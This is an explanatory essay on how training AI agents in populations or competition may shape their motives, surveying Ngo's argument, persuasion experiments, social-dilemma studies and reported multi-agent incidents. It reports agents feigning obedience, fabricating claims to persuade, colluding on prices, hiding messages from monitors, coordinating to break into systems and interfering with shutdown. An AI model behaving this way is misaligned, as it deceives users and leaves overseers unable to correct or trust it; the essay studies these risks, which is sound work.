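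These games tested adults, so their results don't show when differences between societies arise. Hamann and colleagues note that across cultures, three- and four-year-olds tend to keep most of a windfall for themselves, and that children begin to share more equally as they approach school age. If young children in different societies are this similar, the differences between adults probably develop later, as children learn local norms. Giving the same game to children of different ages in several societies would test this directly.

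Interaction therefore probably shapes people's values, but humans are already disposed to learn norms from others, so they are a poor guide to how group life would affect a learner without this disposition.

### Fair to whom?

Chimpanzees also cooperate to patrol the borders of their territory and attack rivals. They share food only within their own group, while bonobos, which are just as closely related to us, also share with other groups, according to *Bonobos cooperate across social groups* in Science News Explores. Both species are highly social, so living in a group does not by itself determine how an animal treats outsiders.

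In humans, fairness within a group and aggression toward outsiders may have spread together. Henrich and colleagues argue that norms of cooperation helped societies trade and build things together, but also fight. They think these norms spread partly through conquest.

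## The argument that training in a population shapes motives nobody chose

Natural selection favored human ancestors only for leaving surviving offspring, but people also want friends, status, fairness and sometimes revenge. Many of these desires probably evolved because people had to live with one another. In a 2020 series of posts called *Shaping safer goals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that something similar could happen to AI agents that train together for a long time. Developers would choose the reward, but the agents' interactions would largely determine what they came to want. Ngo described the remedies he proposed in the series as speculative brainstorming.

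### From gathering food to running a company

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system needs a series of suitable tasks to develop general intelligence, and designing them by hand may be very difficult. Developers may therefore put many agents in a rich simulated world and let them challenge one another.
2. The reward in that world will probably be something simple, such as collecting virtual food. To get more food than their rivals, the agents may work out the world's physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Developers will care about these skills much more than about the food.
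3. Motives can develop in the same way. Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any situation, so training will reinforce them over and over.
4. Once the agents have general skills, they will need little further training to do useful work. People similarly learn a modern job in a few years, with brains that evolved for other purposes.
5. Such brief training is unlikely to remove motives that earlier training reinforced for so long.

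Suppose a company trains one of these agents to be a CEO and doesn't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose its desire for resources. It could also keep the desire and conclude that the best way to satisfy it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, the agent would look like a good CEO during training. Ngo thought the second outcome was more likely because it takes only one new inference, while the first requires removing a deeply reinforced goal.

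The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources as a means to it. Ngo argues that at an earlier stage, while its goals are still forming, an agent could come to want resources for their own sake because gathering them kept helping it succeed.

Developers could try to penalize bad behavior in the simulated world, but it is hard to say what counts as bad there. Taking a rival's virtual food harms nobody and may teach a useful skill. When the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment locked the ramps so that the seekers couldn't use them, they were playing well.

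Ngo explains how a dangerous motive could arise, but not how likely this is. The claim that feigning obedience is easier to learn than giving up a goal is an intuition about neural networks, not a measurement. Ngo also acknowledged that much of the argument applies to a single agent in a complex world. For example, a lone agent that had to survive long winters might also learn to hoard.

Other agents matter more for motives such as the desire to deceive, manipulate or dominate others. Ngo thought it plausible that competition produced these motives in humans. One reader replied that honesty evolved among humans too. Another answered that honesty is an advantage when a group can punish lying, and that an AI system dealing with humans might not face that pressure. If both are right, the effect of training in a population depends heavily on what the agents can detect and punish.

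### Teaching obedience early

Ngo's main remedy was to put humans, or characters that represent them, into the simulated world and give the agents large rewards for following their instructions. Those instructions, such as an order for a hungry agent to give its food away, should often conflict with what the agents already want. If a greedy agent would follow 95 out of 100 instructions anyway, only the other five help distinguish obedience from greed. He even suggested including some instructions that nobody would want followed in the real world, so that the agents would learn to put obedience above everything else. He meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction, not just its wording.

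*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) objects that agents might follow instructions only because they believe it will help them gain resources. Telling agents to give food away would expose one that grabs food whenever it can, but an agent that expects a penalty for disobedience would comply and go undetected. That agent might stop obeying once nobody could penalize it.

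Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but thought it mattered how early the training happened. Training an agent to be a CEO might begin when 99% of its training is over, while obedience training could begin after 20%, before other motives are so firmly established. For humans, even 99% may be too low, since 10,000 years of civilization are only about 0.005% of the roughly 200 million years since the first mammals. Starting early would probably help, but nobody knows how early it has to be. Researchers could test this by introducing the same instructions at different points in training, then checking whether the agents still obey when they have no reason to expect a penalty.

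Checking obedience is also a practical problem. People can't watch millions of simulated games, so a program would usually have to judge whether the agents had obeyed. One reader imagined telling agents to jump and rewarding those that stayed off the ground longest, which might teach them to climb trees instead.

In another version of the idea, agents learn to obey other agents. A planner gets detailed instructions for a task it can't do alone. A worker earns the same reward but gets only short commands from the planner. The task changes partway through, so the worker has to keep listening. It also works with many planners so that it doesn't learn to obey just one. Ngo hoped that with enough variety, pursuing any other goal would sometimes earn the worker less reward than following orders.

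But a worker trained this way might obey only agents like the ones it trained with. Hubinger worried more generally that agents could learn to cooperate with each other and still treat us as we might treat aliens very different from ourselves. One reason to take this seriously is that chimpanzees can share food within their group and still attack their neighbors.

### Simpler training and smaller groups

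Ngo next proposed starting with competition between agents, because it might develop intelligence fastest, and then moving to safer kinds of training. The agent would go on to varied tasks in a large simulation, then to limited tasks such as games, and finally to answering questions. Ngo guessed that the safer kinds of training are difficult mainly at the start. An already intelligent agent explores better, so it can learn from tasks where a beginner would learn nothing.

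He compared this to Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was 2 but earned a university degree in four years. He thought she could learn from so little information because evolution had already prepared her brain.

This proposal works only if dangerous motives from the first stage fade later, and the CEO example is a reason to expect they won't. Ngo was very uncertain about this. He suggested that researchers might find the parts of the network responsible for its goals and remove them before the next stage, which would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone had in 2020.

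A third set of remedies applies after training. Ngo pointed out in *AGIs as collectives* that a developer who trained only one agent would still want to run many copies, so groups of AI agents will probably exist however each agent was trained. A group is easier to restrict than one enormous network, because the developer can run fewer members or limit their communication. For example, a large, nearly isolated group could work out the physics of a new energy source. A smaller group could then design power plants, and a few copies could run each plant.

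The large group might hide a flaw in its designs for those few copies to exploit. Ngo's main answer was to never give the large group detailed information about human society. Limiting communication could also make the agents' messages easier to monitor, although under a tight limit they might compress their messages until people could no longer read them.

In Filan's 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo advised researchers to make a single agent safe first and not rely on "messy multi-agent dynamics". He expected that if one agent was aligned, a collection of its copies would be too. Recent evidence makes that doubtful. Anthropic (2026) studied teams of agents that had each received alignment training, and found that working as a team led to less ethical but more effective solutions.

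Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a similar conclusion from real events. In one, hackers divided an attack among several AI agents to get around the safeguards. In another, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to break into another company's systems. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. A plan that depends on limiting communication between agents has to prevent them from using unapproved channels like this one.

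### Cooperation as a source of good values

Other researchers conclude, more hopefully, that if interaction shapes motives, the right kind of interaction might be the best way to produce good motives.

In *Metta Learning*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, David Bloomin proposed a method based on kin selection, the evolutionary theory that animals help relatives because relatives carry many of the same genes. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would give his life for two brothers or eight cousins, since a brother shares on average half of a person's genes and a cousin an eighth. Bloomin's agents similarly receive part of one another's rewards. Suppose an agent can give up one unit of reward so that its partner gains three. It comes out ahead by 0.5 if it receives half of its partner's reward (−1 + ½ × 3), but loses 0.625 if it receives only an eighth. A developer can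 create any mixture of cooperation and competition by changing these shares.

Bloomin hoped that such worlds would produce both generally intelligent and cooperative agents, but the talk reported no results. Ngo thought it would be easier to teach cooperation by rewarding agents for one another's success than by redesigning their world. But he noted that such agents might still come to value resources, because resources would help both them and their partners. Sharing rewards also gives an agent no reason to help anyone whose reward it doesn't share, which could include every human.

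According to Deep Tech Week, Bloomin founded Softmax in 2025 with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch and briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. Shear rejects the usual approach to alignment, which he describes as control and steering. He wants "organic alignment", in which AI systems learn to care about people and can refuse harmful requests, according to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*. a16z, a venture capital firm, is an investor in Softmax.

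Shear's goal is quite different from that of Ngo, who told Filan that by "aligned" he roughly meant "obedient". An obedient system could do great harm for a malicious owner, but a system that can refuse could also refuse to let people correct it, so it would already need to have good values.

Softmax's first public test was a game called Cogs vs Clips. The agents, called Cogs, could communicate only through their movements and simple symbols such as hearts, and Softmax gave each team a single score. The company presented the game as a way to measure agents' capacity for alignment. The game requires agents to understand their teammates, but it is not a social dilemma, because no agent can gain by betraying teammates who share its score. A high score shows that a team coordinates well, which a group with harmful aims could also do.

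Softmax planned a suite of such games, but at one stage its *CoGames* software listed only this one. The company later retired *CoGames*, and in 2026 it was offering leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents. Softmax has shown that it can build worlds in which agents benefit from cooperating, but there is little public evidence so far that agents trained in them care about people or behave better in other settings.

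Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment", which depends less on each agent having good motives. They compare training from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that such training can work for billions of agents. Human societies also rely on institutions with defined roles. For example, a court needs a judge, attorneys and a jury, but can work whoever fills these roles. Similarly, an AI system at a government labor department could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and other AI systems could check the government's own systems.

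The essay reports no test of this idea. The failures in Anthropic's teams are a good reason to design rules for groups as well as for single agents, but they don't show that such rules would work. Courts also rely on the judge and the accused having different interests. If copies of one model filled both roles, they might share blind spots or even help each other against the people they were supposed to serve.

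A more modest use of multi-agent training has had better results. Jaques's *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* describes training two language models against each other. The attacker looks for requests that will get a harmful answer, and the defender learns to handle them safely. The attacker has to keep finding new kinds of request, which makes the defender safer. The result shows that competition between models can sometimes make them safer, but not that good values emerge from cooperation, because the developers decided what good behavior was and rewarded it directly.

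### How the argument fits the models of 2026

The leading models of 2026 learned first from text and then from rewards, mostly for completing tasks, with some work alongside other agents. This differs from the development Ngo described. In 2020 Hubinger considered it an open question whether powerful AI would need reinforcement learning at all, and suggested that imitating people might teach a system to pursue goals. Language models seem to have learned much of this ability through imitation, though reward training then made them considerably more capable.

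The first step of Ngo's argument, that general intelligence comes from a world of interacting agents, has mostly not held up, and this weakens the third step too. A model learning to predict the next word of a recipe isn't rewarded for hoarding food or finding allies, so the first stage of its training doesn't directly reinforce those drives. But its training text also describes many people who hoard and scheme, and the model may learn to imitate them.

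Learning from text also affects the remedies. A language model already has some idea of what people mean by an instruction, so it should be easier to teach it to obey humans than an agent trained only with other programs. But its training text also describes employees who flatter a boss they hope to replace, so it doesn't need to invent feigned obedience. Developers can't keep it ignorant of human society either, and they have moved from predicting text toward longer tasks in larger environments. This is the opposite of the order Ngo proposed, though he had already noticed the trend in 2020.

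The second step has held up better. Models learn useful behavior that nobody rewarded directly, such as the self-questioning that appeared in a small model trained only for correct answers and the right format. Motives could develop the same way, but the behavior that helps on most tasks may now be finding out how the task is scored. METR concluded that this was the main motive of the OpenAI agents in the break-in. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have worked together as a means to that end.

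There is less evidence that models want to survive. In some tests, models have interfered with their own shutdown. But *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that two older OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped interfering when they were clearly told that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Unclear instructions are therefore a simpler explanation than a survival drive. The test can't rule out such a drive, though, because a model feigning obedience would also comply.

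The last two steps depend on how much training comes before and after a motive forms. If a model acquires a bad motive during long reward training, brief safety training afterward could teach it to hide the motive instead of giving it up. This is still a serious concern, even for a model that has never interacted with another agent. Ngo's original concern about populations would apply most directly if developers trained models for long periods in competition for money, users or computing power.

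## Language models trained to win customers, votes and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a small version of such a competition for users. They trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small models that anyone can download. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches from the product's description. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on both pitches and chose one. In the other tasks, the model wrote campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, or social media posts from news articles.

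El and Zou tried two ways of training a model on the audience's reactions. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it why a message had worked. The table shows how the models trained with text feedback did on products, candidates and articles they had not trained on. El and Zou used a third AI model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for problems.

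| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading or unsupported claims, before and after | Other problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
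| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most problems became more common, but the paper's summary makes the increases sound larger than they were. It reports 14.0% more deceptive marketing and a 6.3% increase in sales. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three extra pitches in 1,024. The two figures come from different training runs, and the run with the 6.3-point sales gain had only 5.7% more deception. The summary's election figures also combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The most striking result, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, comes from a single run, but Llama's disinformation fell after the same training.

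"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source. In one example, a post gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78. This is a reasonable test for invented figures, but it doesn't show intent to mislead.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by their age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Averaged over both models and both training methods, populist language again rose, by 19%, and misleading sales claims rose by 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

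The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. In 925 choices by 38 participants, the trained version of Llama won 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as it had with simulated customers. The participants saw only the two pitches, so they could not have known when a detail was invented, such as the "silicone" in one pitch for a watch case whose description never mentioned the material.

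Every prompt included an instruction to stay true to the source, but the increases still occurred. El and Zou did not test prompts without it, so we don't know how much it helped. The instruction also competed with training, which rewarded whatever the audience preferred, whether or not it was true.

### Competition or approval?

The two messages in each training contest came from the same model, so there was no separate rival that learned from losing or responded to the model's latest tactics. The harm that El and Zou attribute to competition may instead have come from training a model to please an audience that could not check its claims.

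An experiment in which the model had no rival supports this explanation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model act as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. It had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised a skeptical juror's belief from 10% to an average of 59%. After 100 training steps it raised it to 96%, but it also fabricated more than six claims per trial, up from about one. The model also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks it had not been trained on.

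This kind of harm can therefore occur without competition, though competition could still make it worse. Fabrication was more common with a skeptical juror than with a neutral one, and a good rival might also make an audience harder to win over.

Rewarding persuasion doesn't always produce a clear rise in deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before training. Training that favored the business raised this by at most 8 percentage points, which could have been chance. One form of training that favored honesty lowered it to 40%.

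To separate competition from approval, researchers could train copies of one model in four ways, with the same audience and the same amount of training:

- on ratings of one pitch at a time
- on choices between two of its own pitches, as El and Zou did
- on contests with a rival that never changes
- on contests with a rival that also learns

They would then compare how often the copies made things up at the same level of persuasiveness. If all four did so equally often, the cause would be the pursuit of approval. If the last copy made things up much more often, the learning rival would be adding to the dishonesty. The test would also be worth repeating with customers who could read the product description, since invented details might then lose sales.

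### Why selfish learners can all end up worse off

In El and Zou's contests, one side's gain was the other's loss, so cooperating could not benefit both. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone acts selfishly. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The version in the table comes from Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

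| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B cooperates with probability *q*. A can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from cooperating and 2*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever B does, so an agent that learns by trial and error gradually defects more often. The same is true of B, so both end up defecting and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

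Playing repeatedly can change this if the partner reciprocates. A partner playing tit for tat cooperates first and then copies A's last move. Against this partner, A gets 100 over 100 rounds by always cooperating, but only 2 by always defecting, all of it in the first round. But two beginners rarely start out reciprocating, so neither has a reason to learn to cooperate.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment showing how the surroundings of neural network agents affect what they learn. Two agents collected apples that grew back after a while. Each could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a time. Firing earned no reward, but it left more apples for the shooter. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to shoot often when apples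 were scarce.

Larger networks made the apple gatherers more aggressive but made agents more cooperative in a second game, about hunting in a pack. In each game, the larger network was better at learning the harder behavior. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that language models also fall into these traps, even though their training data includes a great deal about cooperation and they have usually been trained to be helpful. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, with each model playing against itself. Every model drifted toward defection in the prisoner's dilemma and ended up playing greedily in the other two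 games.

In one of those games, Trust-and-Split, players can lose many points by being greedy. Two players divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. Each player knows only its own hand in rock-paper-scissors, and the winning hand determines who values the coins more, so they have to talk to find out. If both then ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more gets them all, the average is 50, and the players take turns being the one who values them more. After ordinary training, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for everything.

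### Changing the reward and the partners

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent for the total both receive. In Trust-and-Split this raised the average to 49.9, almost the maximum. But when these cooperative agents met greedy ones, they got 17.5 and the greedy ones got 50.6. The cooperative agents had only played with generous partners, so they'd had no reason to learn to protect themselves.

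Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how an agent learns from its own reward. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than expected. In simplified form, the signal that strengthens or weakens an action is

own advantage + *β* × (partner's advantage) × (sum of own recent advantages)

where *β* sets the weight of the second part. Suppose *β* is 1 and a generous action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent has been doing well lately, with recent advantages adding up to 2, the signal is −1 + 1 × 2 = 1, and the agent becomes more generous. If its partner has been exploiting it and the sum is −2, the signal is −3, and it becomes less so. The agent learns something like tit for tat.

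Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 when playing each other in Trust-and-Split, and they lost only narrowly to greedy opponents, 26.2 to 30.0. A new agent trained to get as much as possible from one of them learned to cooperate. But the method was not reliable. Two of eight Qwen runs still produced greedy agents, and training broke down with a different model.

Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on their training partners. Weis and colleagues trained small networks on the prisoner's dilemma in the table, using ordinary reinforcement learning. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs that cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities after each possible outcome. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, and they learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the simple programs, or told the agents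 who their partners were, the agents learned to defect.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, and trained agents separately to check each one:

1. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to work out during a game how its partner behaves, and to adapt.
2. A partner can exploit an agent that adapts, by making cooperation its best available response while giving little in return.
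3. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other toward cooperation.

The third step was less stable with one of their two learning methods, and some runs fell back into defection.

Varied opponents alone are not always enough to prevent greed. Piche and colleagues also had their language models play against saved copies of their earlier selves. This did not prevent greed without Advantage Alignment, although in one game Advantage Alignment failed when the saved copies were left out. Earlier versions of a greedy agent may be too similar to one another to help, while random programs include a few that reward cooperation. This is only a guess, because the games and models were so different.

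Both methods teach agents to cooperate with partners who can retaliate, but that doesn't mean the agents care about those partners. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment took somewhat more than their share from partners who always cooperated. The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment often defected once they recognized a program that did not reciprocate. A person who trusts an AI agent and can't check its work is in much the same position as a partner who always cooperates.

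Developers can also penalize bad behavior directly. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining a penalty for misleading tactics with instructions on acceptable tactics and some honest examples to imitate. Training the model to recognize fabrications did not reliably help on its own. Penalizing a behavior requires detecting it, which is easier when claims can be checked against a fixed list of evidence than in ordinary conversation.

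### Selection without motives

Ngo's argument concerned drives that agents develop during training. A population can also get worse when its members learn nothing and do not know they are competing.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results.

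In one market, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so it made money only if it was right more than 80% of the time. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote, with no penalty for mistakes. At the initial average of 309 tokens per answer, an agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds. The survivors wrote less, and accuracy fell to 10% because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right.

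Rewording alone did not cause the decline. In a third version, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%, though that increase could have been due to chance. As Pilgrim and colleagues stress, nobody rewarded inaccuracy in the second market, but wrong answers still earned full price. Real customers would pay that only if they couldn't tell the answers were wrong, so the result is most worrying for work that is hard to check.

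Selection can also favor cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another, and the more successful half of each generation passed advice to the next. Under the same rule, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. The experiment had no version without selection, so the advice might have changed for other reasons.

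### When cooperation harms everyone else

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

The payoff table above also describes two shops that can either keep their prices high or undercut each other. If both keep prices high, they earn more than if both undercut, but at their customers' expense. Training agents to find mutually profitable arrangements could therefore make them better at fixing prices, unless their reward also takes the customers into account.

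Pricing programs can learn to collude without anyone intending it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, learned to charge prices above competitive levels. Language models can do something similar without special training. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided up a market, each specializing in certain products, although they could not message one another. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program that improved the agents' instructions made their collusion more stable, and the strategies also worked in markets the agents had not seen.

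Banning messages would not be enough to stop collusion, because agents can respond to one another's prices and output. Communication also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the greedy players of Trust-and-Split talked honestly and still wasted most of the possible gain. Another agent in that study learned to lie. When it played against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model went along with it.

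In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language models that interacted repeatedly settled on shared conventions, and the group sometimes favored a particular convention even though its members showed no preference when tested alone. These conventions were harmless and visible, but models could use a private convention to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Hammond and colleagues list this practice, called steganography, as a form of collusion.

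The most serious form of collusion would be against human oversight. The OpenAI agents whose unauthorized coordination METR (2026) investigated seem to have worked together because it helped them reach a goal, which doesn't require loyalty to one another. To test for loyalty, researchers could put an agent in charge of reporting misconduct, make sure it had nothing to gain by staying silent, and see whether it protected a copy of itself more than it would protect another company's model or a person. Such loyalty would matter because many proposals for making AI safer rely on one AI system to check another, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

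### Trained together or meeting later

The greedy language models in Piche and colleagues' study became greedy by training together. This is a different risk from the one in the experiments on market division and conventions, where the models had finished training before they interacted. A developer that trains agents together can change their rewards and partners, and can stop training if they start to exploit one another. When agents from several companies interact in a market, no developer controls all of them, and Advantage Alignment is hard to use because it requires the partner's rewards during training.

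Agents that have never trained together can also deceive as soon as they compete. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had language models bid for work. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, OpenAI and Grok had deception rates between 84% and 94%. The models had not yet had a chance to adapt to the contest, so the deception must have come from their earlier training, the situation, or both.

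Making each agent faithful to its own user would not be enough either. Two agents that work for rival fishing companies could both follow their instructions perfectly and still leave no fish to catch. Whoever runs the place where agents meet may have more influence than the developers. Pilgrim and colleagues used the same model in both of their markets, and the rules for payment and survival determined whether it ended up right 94% of the time or 10%.

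Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to deal with one another. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, was too cooperative to withstand a much smaller model that had trained against it. A test without an opponent would have missed this weakness. A developer that never trained its models together would avoid the risks of such training but not the risks of interaction after release, because customers would still use its models alongside and against other companies' models.
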